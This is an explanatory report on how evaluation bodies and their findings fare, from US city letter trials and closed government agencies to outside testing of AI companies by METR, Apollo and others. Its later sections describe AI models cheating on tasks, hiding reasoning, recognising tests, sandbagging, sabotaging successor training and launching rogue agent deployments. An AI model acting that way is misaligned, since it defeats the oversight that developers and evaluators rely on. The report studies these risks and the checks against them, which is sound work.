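| All 73 trials | 27 |
| Clear improvement | 30 |
| Improvement that could be due to chance | 25 |
| No improvement | 25 |
| City already sent a similar message | 67 |
| City created the message for the trial | 12 |

Whether a city acted on a trial's results depended most on whether it had been sending a similar message before the trial. The strength of the evidence made little difference. When a city had already been sending a similar message, a member of staff was responsible for it and only had to change the wording. Cities without an earlier message usually stopped sending anything once the trial was over.

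Nobody assigned cities at random to old or new messages, so something else might explain the gap, and the researchers checked the most obvious possibilities. Postage costs do not explain it, because the gap was just as large for emails. It also appeared between trials in the same city, so it does not only reflect differences between cities. Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 researchers, officials and others to predict the results. On average, they expected a gap of 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55.

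Evidence did seem to affect decisions where it was easy to act on. In the 21 trials that tested new versions of existing messages, cities kept 90 per cent of the versions that clearly worked and 45 per cent of the others, although these groups are small. Overall, DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities got only a third of the benefit they would have had from keeping every version that improved results.

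### Why the briefing worked better than the mailing

The Brazilian session gave mayors one cheap action to take in a policy area they controlled. A mayor could ask the tax office to send the letters, and nobody else had to change how they worked. The English materials covered many aspects of teaching literacy and went mostly to head teachers, who did not teach most of the lessons. Test scores would rise only if heads passed the ideas on, teachers changed their lessons, and the new lessons were better than the old ones.

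Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. Hjort and colleagues counted towns that sent letters, without checking whether more tax came in, while the English trials measured test scores. If the Octopus researchers had counted the teachers in the mailing trial who tried a new technique, they might have found some. The mayors who attended a briefing had also chosen to come, whereas thousands of English headteachers received materials they had not asked for. A briefing might have less effect on mayors who had no interest in the subject.

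Having the authority to adopt a tested change is not enough if nobody is responsible for continuing it. The American officials had the power to keep their new letters and had seen the results themselves, but most of the letters created for a trial lapsed. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session had more effect in towns that already sent reminders, though other explanations fitted the data too. When they asked American city officials what would help most to keep a successful message going, the officials ranked support from senior decision-makers first, and reminders and stronger evidence last. The researchers suggest that agencies consider whether they have the staff and systems to continue a change before they choose to test it.

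*The Literacy Octopus* describes how the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) moved towards more structured support after the Octopus trials, including a network of schools that train others to use research. The EEF also checks the content of England's national training programmes for teachers against the evidence. New teachers have to take this training, so research can reach them without relying on head teachers to read booklets. But a national programme leaves no control group, which makes it hard to tell whether the training helps new teachers' pupils learn more.

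## How evidence bodies lost money, staff or independence, 1981 to 2026

If an evidence body's findings change decisions, someone will have a reason to get rid of it. Medicare almost always took the National Center for Health Care Technology's advice on which treatments to pay for, but the center lasted about three years.

The US Congress created the National Center for Health Care Technology in 1978 to find out which medical tests, devices and procedures worked and were worth their cost. Congress usually sets up a body and caps its spending in one law, then decides each year how much money to give it. The law allowed the centre up to $73 million over three years, but Blumenthal (1983), in *Federal Policy toward Health Care Technology*, reports that it received only $7.8 million.

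The centre answered more than 70 requests from Medicare, and about 40 per cent of its opinions advised against paying. Estimates of the savings ranged from $100 million to several billion. The advice used 30 to 40 per cent of the centre's budget, or about $3 million at most over its lifetime, so even the lowest savings estimate is more than thirty times the cost.

The American Medical Association objected that no government body was competent to judge treatments. An association of 450 device manufacturers feared that mistaken evaluations would hold back new products or ruin small companies, and wanted the centre to stop listing technologies that were about to come into use. But the device association's officials privately supported the centre's advice to Medicare, because they expected Medicare to make such decisions anyway and thought the centre improved those decisions.

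The centre also had opponents inside the government. The National Institutes of Health had its own small office for summarising research, and officials there told congressional staff that the centre was unnecessary. David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, had opposed the centre since he was in Congress and called its supporters "latter-day Luddites". In 1981 Congress renewed the centre's legal authority but gave it no money, and the centre closed that October.

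Medicare still had to decide what to pay for, so the health department soon revived the advisory work in another agency, the National Center for Health Services Research. The closed centre had also funded about twenty research projects, but these had never won much support, and senior officials could not see how they would use the results.

### Congress closes its own adviser

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain the likely effects of new technologies to its members, who had complained that government departments knew far more about technology than they did. The office described the options and left the choice to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, its governing board had six members from each party and appointed a director for up to six years. The office produced about 750 reports and papers.

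Critics complained that the Office of Technology Assessment could take 18 months or more to produce a report, and that Congress had often voted by then. Many Republicans also thought the office leaned to the left, especially after it cast doubt on Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Senator Jesse Helms called that work "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, replied that the office had seen that the technology would not work as claimed and had said so.

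Republicans won control of both houses in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink the government, and Congress then stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible, admitted that the office had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Other members tried and failed to save part of it by moving most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service, at about two-thirds of the cost. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, described staff still hard at work a week before the office closed.

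The office cost $21.3 million in its last full year. The Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) describes the saving from closing it as "largely symbolic". New leaders who wanted to cut other people's budgets could say they had cut their own first.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. GAO, Congress's audit office, took over some of the work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a larger science office with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. Packard was right that another agency could do the work, but GAO took more than twenty years to build a unit of similar size.

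### Back surgeons against a federal agency

In 1989 Congress replaced the National Center for Health Services Research with the larger Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR). The agency funded studies of which treatments worked and turned the results into guidelines for doctors. One of its research teams found that spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the back, had common complications and no evidence to support it.

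The North American Spine Society, an association of back surgeons, attacked the team's methods and worried that insurers would use the findings to limit operations. According to an account reproduced in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, the surgeon Neil Kahanovitz then founded a lobby group, the Center for Patient Advocacy, which organised a letter-writing campaign. He also used personal contacts to win over several Republican congressmen, including one who employed one of Kahanovitz's patients.

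The surgeons might have achieved little in a different year. But House Republicans already distrusted the agency because it had supplied figures for President Clinton's failed health reform, and the House Budget Committee accused it of advocacy. GAO and the Office of Technology Assessment had also criticised the guideline programme. The House voted to cut the agency's budget by more than half, though the final cut for 1996 was about a fifth.

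Other parts of the health industry came to its defence. In June 1996 a House subcommittee cut $19 million from the agency's next budget and restored it the same day. AHCPR's *Media Advisory Regarding FY97 Funding* (1996) credits "broad-based support from the health care industry". Eye surgeons had attacked the agency's cataract research in 1993, but stopped when the data helped them rebut a claim that many of their operations were unnecessary.

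The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) stopped writing guidelines in 1996. Guidelines were the work most likely to discourage surgeons from operating, and giving them up let the agency keep most of its money. Its next head, John Eisenberg, was a well-connected doctor who had been at university with Bill Frist, a Republican senator. According to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003), Congress renewed the agency in 1999 with overwhelming support and renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). While the bill was going through, the trade magazine *Managed Care* (1999) reported that Congress intended to steer the agency away from anything resembling guidelines.

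### Money that Congress voted and the agency did not spend

A House committee voted 30 to 21 in June 2015 to abolish the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), according to PCPCC's *Could AHRQ Really Be Eliminated?* (2015). The agency survived, but in 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy, as part of a reorganisation meant to cut 10,000 jobs and save $1.8 billion a year across the health department. The official aim was research that better supported the department's priorities, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHRQ merger raises questions about future of safety, quality work*. FABBS's *What is Happening at AHRQ?* (2026) reports that the administration also said in its budget requests that AHRQ paid for work outside those priorities, and called its research on digital health "harmful".

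Congress refused the merger and gave AHRQ $345 million for 2026, a cut of 6.4 per cent (Roll Call, 2026). In earlier decades that decision would have settled the agency's future. But Allen (2026), in *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency*, found that by late July the agency had spent less than $15 million on grants and had not awarded a new one for over a year. Its staff had already fallen from 298 to 103, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*. The health department told Roll Call that AHRQ's leadership was making sure the agency's work fitted its core mission and delivered value.

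On 15 July the agency also began ending grants it had awarded. AcademyHealth's *The Research Was Working. Then AHRQ Funding Stopped* (2026) counts at least 150 such grants, many for studies still enrolling patients. AcademyHealth has a stake because it represents health researchers, who depend on these grants. The president's budget for 2027 again proposes abolishing the agency.

Two members of the House asked GAO to investigate whether the administration had broken the Impoundment Control Act, a 1974 law that limits a president's power to withhold money Congress has approved. GAO's decision, *Department of Health and Human Services*, came out on 7 October 2026, a week after the financial year ended. GAO can sue to release withheld money, but that would not restore a research team that had already disbanded.

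### Education and aid research in 2025

The Institute of Education Sciences had stronger legal protection than AHRQ, with a fixed term for its director and freedom to publish. In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, cancelled 89 of the institute's contracts, which the team valued at $881 million. The next month the education department laid off about 90% of the institute's staff. The administration called the contracts wasteful, and Trump wanted to close the whole education department.

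The director's protections helped little because the last director's term had ended in 2024, leaving only an acting head. They also covered publication, but the administration had cut off the work that would have led to publications. Research associations sued, but in June 2025 federal judges declined to order the department to restore the work while the cases continued. In July the Supreme Court let the department's layoffs go ahead. The department restarted a minority of the contracts. Congress rejected a proposal to cut the institute's budget by about two-thirds.

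Most evaluation at USAID was tied to the programmes the agency funded. If a programme stops halfway through a trial, researchers may never learn what the full version would have achieved. In March 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, ended 83 per cent of USAID's programmes, saying they did not serve the national interest and in some cases harmed it. In July the State Department absorbed what was left. In September the Supreme Court allowed the administration to withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved.

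Private donors kept some of the work going. Development Innovation Ventures, a USAID fund that paid for tests of new ideas, restarted as an independent charity. The White House budget office also lost its team of evidence and evaluation experts, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Mexico's council and a British charity

In Mexico, the government weakened CONEVAL, the council that oversaw evaluations of social programmes, several years before abolishing it. A 2014 constitutional amendment was supposed to make the council autonomous, but Congress never appointed the new board, so the council remained part of the executive. In July 2019, less than eight months after taking office, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador replaced its longtime head, Gonzalo Hernández Licona, who had just publicly criticised the government's budget cuts.

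In December 2024 the governing party and its allies changed the constitution to abolish CONEVAL and six other bodies. López Obrador and his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, argued that these were expensive and duplicated work the government could do itself. CONEVAL closed in July 2025, and the national statistics agency, INEGI, took over measuring poverty and evaluating social policy. INEGI published new poverty figures that August. It is autonomous under the constitution, so the work was better protected on paper, but INEGI had much less experience of criticising ministries' programmes than of running household surveys.

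The What Works Centre for Wellbeing collected evidence on what improves people's quality of life. It relied on fairly short grants from government departments and other funders, and closed in April 2024 because it could not find secure long-term funding. It left its reports online.

| Body | Legal basis | Money | Main opponents | Trigger | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Center for Health Care Technology, 1981 | 1978 law | Annual vote of Congress | Doctors, device makers, budget office | New president | Advice to Medicare |
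| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | 1972 law | Annual vote of Congress | House Republicans | New majority in Congress | The law; some work at GAO |
| AHCPR, 1995 | 1989 law | Annual vote of Congress | Back surgeons, House Republicans | New majority in Congress | Most of the budget, but not the guidelines |
| AHRQ (formerly AHCPR), 2025–26 | 1999 law | Annual vote of Congress | Trump administration | New president | The law and about a third of the staff |
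| Institute of Education Sciences, 2025 | 2002 law | Annual vote of Congress | Trump administration | New president | The law, a small staff and some contracts |
| USAID's evaluation work, 2025 | Mostly contracts and grants | Aid budget | Trump administration | New president | Projects with other funders |
| CONEVAL, 2025 | 2004 law and the constitution | Federal budget | Governing party | Constitutional amendment | Functions moved to INEGI |
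| What Works Centre for Wellbeing, 2024 | Independent non-profit | Several short grants | None organised | No long-term funding | Published reports |

### Why these bodies were exposed

All the public bodies in the table depended on a single national government for their money, which made a cut hard to survive. But GAO and NICE each depend on one government too, and both are still open. Having several sources of money doesn't help much if one institution controls them all. AHCPR drew on its own budget, a levy on other health agencies and Medicare's trust fund, but needed Congress's approval for each. Opponents used the Medicare money as an argument against the agency. The wellbeing centre had several separate funders, but none had committed enough money for long enough.

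Whether a body already holds its money matters more. Congress voted AHRQ $345 million, but the administration controlled the spending. The Education Endowment Foundation holds its own endowment.

An organised industry that stood to lose from the findings helped to end the National Center for Health Care Technology and nearly ended AHCPR. Blumenthal explains that such opponents have an advantage because the savings from better decisions are spread over millions of people, who have little reason to organise. Medicare covered roughly 28 million people in 1981, so a saving of $100 million came to less than $4 each, while the same decision could ruin a company that made one device. But industry was not the main opponent in any of the other cases, and in 1996 it helped to save AHCPR.

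A shortage of committed users explains fairly well why the wellbeing centre closed and what happened to the 1981 centre's research, but it does not explain what happened to AHRQ. More than 260 organisations backed the agency, according to AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Is Being Dismantled*, and Congress voted to keep it. In 1996 the agency's supporters recovered $19 million in a day because the subcommittee making the decision listened to them, but thirty years later the decision lay with officials who did not need their support.

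The Office of Technology Assessment and CONEVAL do not fit any of these explanations well. No industry led the campaign against either. The office's users also funded it, and even the man who closed it praised its work. CONEVAL's dependence on the federal budget made it vulnerable, but does not explain why the government abolished it along with six very different bodies.

Political control changed shortly before six of the eight cuts, and before the removal of CONEVAL's head. New leaders had little loyalty to evaluators their opponents had built or used. A balanced board did not save the Office of Technology Assessment, because many Republicans saw it as belonging to the Democrats. AHCPR recovered after 1995 partly by finding Republican allies. But eight cases can only suggest a pattern, and small bodies that close quietly are easy to miss.

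### What protected the survivors

Some evidence bodies survive because nobody sees them as a threat. The research-summary office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had six staff and a budget of $2 million, and Reagan's first budget did not cut it. Blumenthal reports that outside groups did not expect the office to affect what regulators or doctors did. The NIH was also popular in Congress.

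Medicare's advisers lasted because officials needed an answer before they could pay a bill. NICE has a similar advantage because the NHS has to decide which drugs to buy. Reports on wellbeing lack this advantage, since almost nobody has to read one before making a decision. Governments can still change the rules for a body whose advice they need, as Britain did with NICE's threshold, but if they closed it they would have to replace it.

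Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a charity that runs trials in poor countries, survived the aid cuts with many separate funders. IPA's *2025 Annual Report* lists the IKEA, Hilton and Jacobs foundations and the British government among them. In June 2026 it had more than 800 staff and offices in 15 countries. It also has 23 teams working with government ministries in ten countries, and these ministries want its findings for their own decisions. They could become difficult partners if a trial embarrassed them. Having many funders also did not fully protect IPA from the cuts, because Britain and France were reducing their aid at the same time as the United States.

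## Outside testing of AI developers and what companies did with it, 2023 to August 2026

Innovations for Poverty Action can run a trial only if a government or charity lets researchers into its programme. Outside evaluators of AI depend even more on the organisations they judge, because the most advanced models run on their developers' own computers and the developers decide who may use them before release.

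METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their systems. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a small research group in California. In March 2023 the team reported on early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It had tested whether either model could copy itself to other computers and obtain money without human help, and concluded that neither yet could. OpenAI acknowledged that the team had not tested the final version of GPT-4. The team became a separate organisation in late 2023.

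METR relies mainly on donations, and it says it cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading AI developers. The companies do not fund METR, but they let it use their models for free.

METR has no right of access, however. In an early post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that its top priority was developing the science of evaluation, and that how much auditing it did would depend partly on whether companies were keen to give it access. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, also by METR, lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download and test without permission.

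Governments set up their own testers. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park that month, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, though no law required them to. Britain renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced models are.

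The United States created a similar institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it in May 2026. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) calls this a striking turn for a government that had promised light regulation.

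In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to the think tank CEPA, the government has also run a classified benchmarking process since then. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check what the government tests or finds.

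Developers still did most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models, and found that 68 per cent were internal. Some outside evaluators had received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders also often had little time and limited access and information. The companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says that outside assessments can help to confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", but in a voluntary system the companies decide which contexts are appropriate.

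### Checking a company's argument

A test shows what a model did during the test. Whether the model is dangerous also depends on how the company trained it, what people use it for and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. Most of the evidence about these factors stays inside the company.

In October 2025 Anthropic set out evidence about sabotage risk in a written argument and let METR criticise it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. They then examined nine ways a model might do serious damage, such as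 corrupting the data used to train its successors.

METR spent about two months reviewing Anthropic's Summer 2025 pilot sabotage risk report. It saw the full report, including the passages Anthropic planned to remove, as well as a draft of the company's internal review and samples of data from its tests. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not quietly trained the model to do worse at the abilities its safety rules covered. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in a test.

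Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises those signs, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It graded the issues it raised as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim, and a critical one would probably change the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues. The total fell partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

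METR also took much of what Anthropic told it on trust. It could not verify the company's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown. Those estimates helped support the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models. METR also could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. To check the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately, but it had interviewed only one person by publication.

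That person's account matched the company's, which is weak evidence. Suppose one employee in five knew that an answer was false and would say so. One interview with a randomly chosen employee would miss the problem 80 per cent of the time, while ten such interviews would miss it about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). When METR announced the review, it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

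The next review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and again agreed that the risk was very low. But in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals from the company's tests, since a model may behave well because it recognises that a scenario is artificial. METR itself had also caught the model cheating in more than 10 per cent of its attempts at one set of long software tasks.

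In a private answer to METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to do suspicious things unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

Anthropic revised this report too after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of these issues was that the company had not clearly stated which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Filling such a gap improves the argument without making the model any safer. METR therefore published its reviews of both versions and recommends that readers use the review of the original (METR, 2026).

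### A survey of sixteen employees

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of another Anthropic report. The section argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. AI research was the main concern, because a model that could do it might speed up AI development dramatically. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that they no longer showed its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

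The most reassuring answer employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 2 per cent and one who put it at 45 would both have chosen it, so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low. The survey may also have encouraged employees to understate the model's abilities, because it introduced the key question as being about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

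Five people nevertheless gave a more worrying answer. Three said the replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question again, and the company counted the missing answer as a no.

Checking only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures the staff. Suppose one participant in five had misunderstood the question, whichever answer they gave. Checking with all 16 participants would change about one worrying answer to reassuring and about two reassuring answers to worrying, leaving six worrying answers. Checking with only the five who first gave worrying answers would leave four. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed its employees hard, but it saw only summaries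 of the conversations.

METR (2026) judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and said that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a scientific field after months of public use. Some of this evidence therefore came from releasing the model. By contrast, American drug companies have had to prove their case before a sale since 1962.

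METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took account of the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. It dropped two objections, one about the miscounted answer and one about the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the question. It still found the evidence inadequate, because better wording could not fix a small survey with such broad answers. Anthropic's argument also still did not account for the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research while people continued to choose its direction.

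Anthropic had the right to redact both spring 2026 reviews or veto their publication. It vetoed neither, and the only redaction made one minor point in the March review less specific. METR could say publicly that each review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

Progress on this was uneven. In October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a fairly light review based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic still had a veto over the review but removed nothing. In November METR reviewed a different section of the same report with far more access to internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed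 that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Besides Anthropic's management, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, had the power to ask for an external review of the August report. The Trust had not done so when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to ask for one next time.

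### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports covered one company's argument about its own models. In May 2026 METR published its own assessment of four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its confidential information METR could publish, and could have some of it removed or anonymized. METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week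 before publication and made small edits in response, but no company had the right to approve the report.

The assessment covered each company's use of AI over a month, whether or not it was about to release a model. This matters because a company can use a powerful model internally long before releasing it. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but not ones that would have been very hard to shut down. No company could veto that finding, so METR had more editorial control than in its reviews for Anthropic.

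Companies could also protect themselves by leaving the exercise. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave for any reason, and METR would not tell the public. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies, with no sign that any others had taken part. The Dutch planning bureau made a similar bargain with opposition parties, publishing their assessments only if the parties used them.

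The option to leave may have persuaded cautious companies to join. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) weighs that benefit against the drawback of letting a developer keep adverse findings from the public. It recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a guarantee that developers cannot block the findings. The guarantee would make the results more credible, but while participation is voluntary, the companies with most to hide could refuse to take part.

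METR disclosed other compromises it had made. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details without notice to readers. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR said that its work relies on good relationships with the companies and that it stood by its conclusions.

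Independent funding did not remove this pressure, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to take part in the next one. The compromises also meant that a customer or regulator could not have learned from the report which of the four companies had the weakest controls.

### How often companies responded

Anthropic corrected its reports when METR found mistakes, but correcting a report is easier than changing a product. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had acted on outsiders' findings. They collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

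| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific, proportionate public response | 154 |

To be among the 211, a finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern a model or developer that the researchers could identify, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety policies. Using those policies makes it harder for companies to dismiss the findings as trivial. The researchers then used criteria they had set in advance to pick out the 179 significant findings.

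They also defined an adequate response strictly. The company had to publicly describe a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly link it to the finding. A general promise to improve safety would not count, nor would a fix made without saying what prompted it. By this standard, 25 of the significant findings had an adequate response and 86 per cent did not.

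The companies may have acted on many of the other 154. Evaluators often tell a developer about a problem before publishing it, so the developer may fix it before release and never mention it. A company may keep quiet about a new safeguard because the details would help people get around it. It may also have found the same problem itself and seen no reason to credit an outsider, or have solved it in the next model as part of a broader change. The definition also leaves out some real responses, such as correcting a misleading sentence in a risk report, because they don't change a model or add a safeguard.

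Judging by the public record, companies could therefore have acted on anywhere from 14 per cent of the significant findings to all of them. DellaVigna and colleagues could be more precise about American cities because they asked each department whether it had kept the new letter. AI companies have a commercial interest in appearing responsive, so asking them would help less unless somebody could check their answers.

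Even if the companies fixed most of the problems, their silence means that a hospital choosing a model cannot tell whether a published weakness is still there. The evaluator who found it may have to test the model again to learn whether the fix worked. Some details need to stay secret, but a company could often say that it had dealt with a particular finding without explaining how.

Governments did little to make up for this. The study found policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal rules on access, on how companies respond to findings and fix problems, and on who checks the fixes. Casper had already taken a position on access as a co-author of the paper by Charnock and colleagues on expanding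 it. A duty to respond would require companies to say whether they had dealt with a finding, so the case for it does not depend on how many of the 154 findings they quietly dealt with.

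## Evaluators working inside AI companies, September to December 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, AI companies usually gave METR access for one review at a time. In September the heads of several companies proposed letting outside evaluators work in company offices and use internal systems much as employees do. People in the field call these outsiders embedded evaluators.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that urged AI companies to slow down together. He thought nobody could verify an agreement to slow down without evaluators inside the companies. Suppose two companies each agree to delay a large training run for three months. Either could start its run in secret, and the other might find out only when a stronger model appeared. An evaluator who could see the company's computing records would have a good chance of noticing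 much sooner.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This pledge is much weaker than Anthropic's or Altman's, because a partner need not have anything like an employee's access.

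Anthropic's second stated reason for letting evaluators in was that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators could read all of it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the company wanted evaluators to monitor: how much of its AI research was done by AI, how well staff oversaw its AI agents, and how it divided its computing power.

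### Why testing a finished model is too late

Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against the people who build them. Outsiders have often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough.

Companies use their models internally long before they sell them. Suppose a company starts using a new model to write its own code in April, and outsiders get two weeks to test it before its release in July. If the model tampered with the training of its successor in April, the outsiders would arrive more than two months too late. Evaluators also can't learn from testing a model whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

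The third reason, which METR had raised in March, is that a model may recognise a test. An embedded evaluator can partly get round this by reading records of the model's everyday work, which the model had less reason to treat as a test.

Apollo's main example is a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The problem arose long before the final version, so Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo had a stake in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But METR had already examined companies' internal use of AI in its May report on rogue deployments, for much the same reasons. Outsiders still need to test finished models because customers use them.

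### What each company offered

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six evaluators equipment and a workspace, and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

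OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and each has its own topic:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control, and asking whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
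- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is judging how well OpenAI's own tests pick up deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
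| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models | A separate topic for each assessor |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of models | No fee for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
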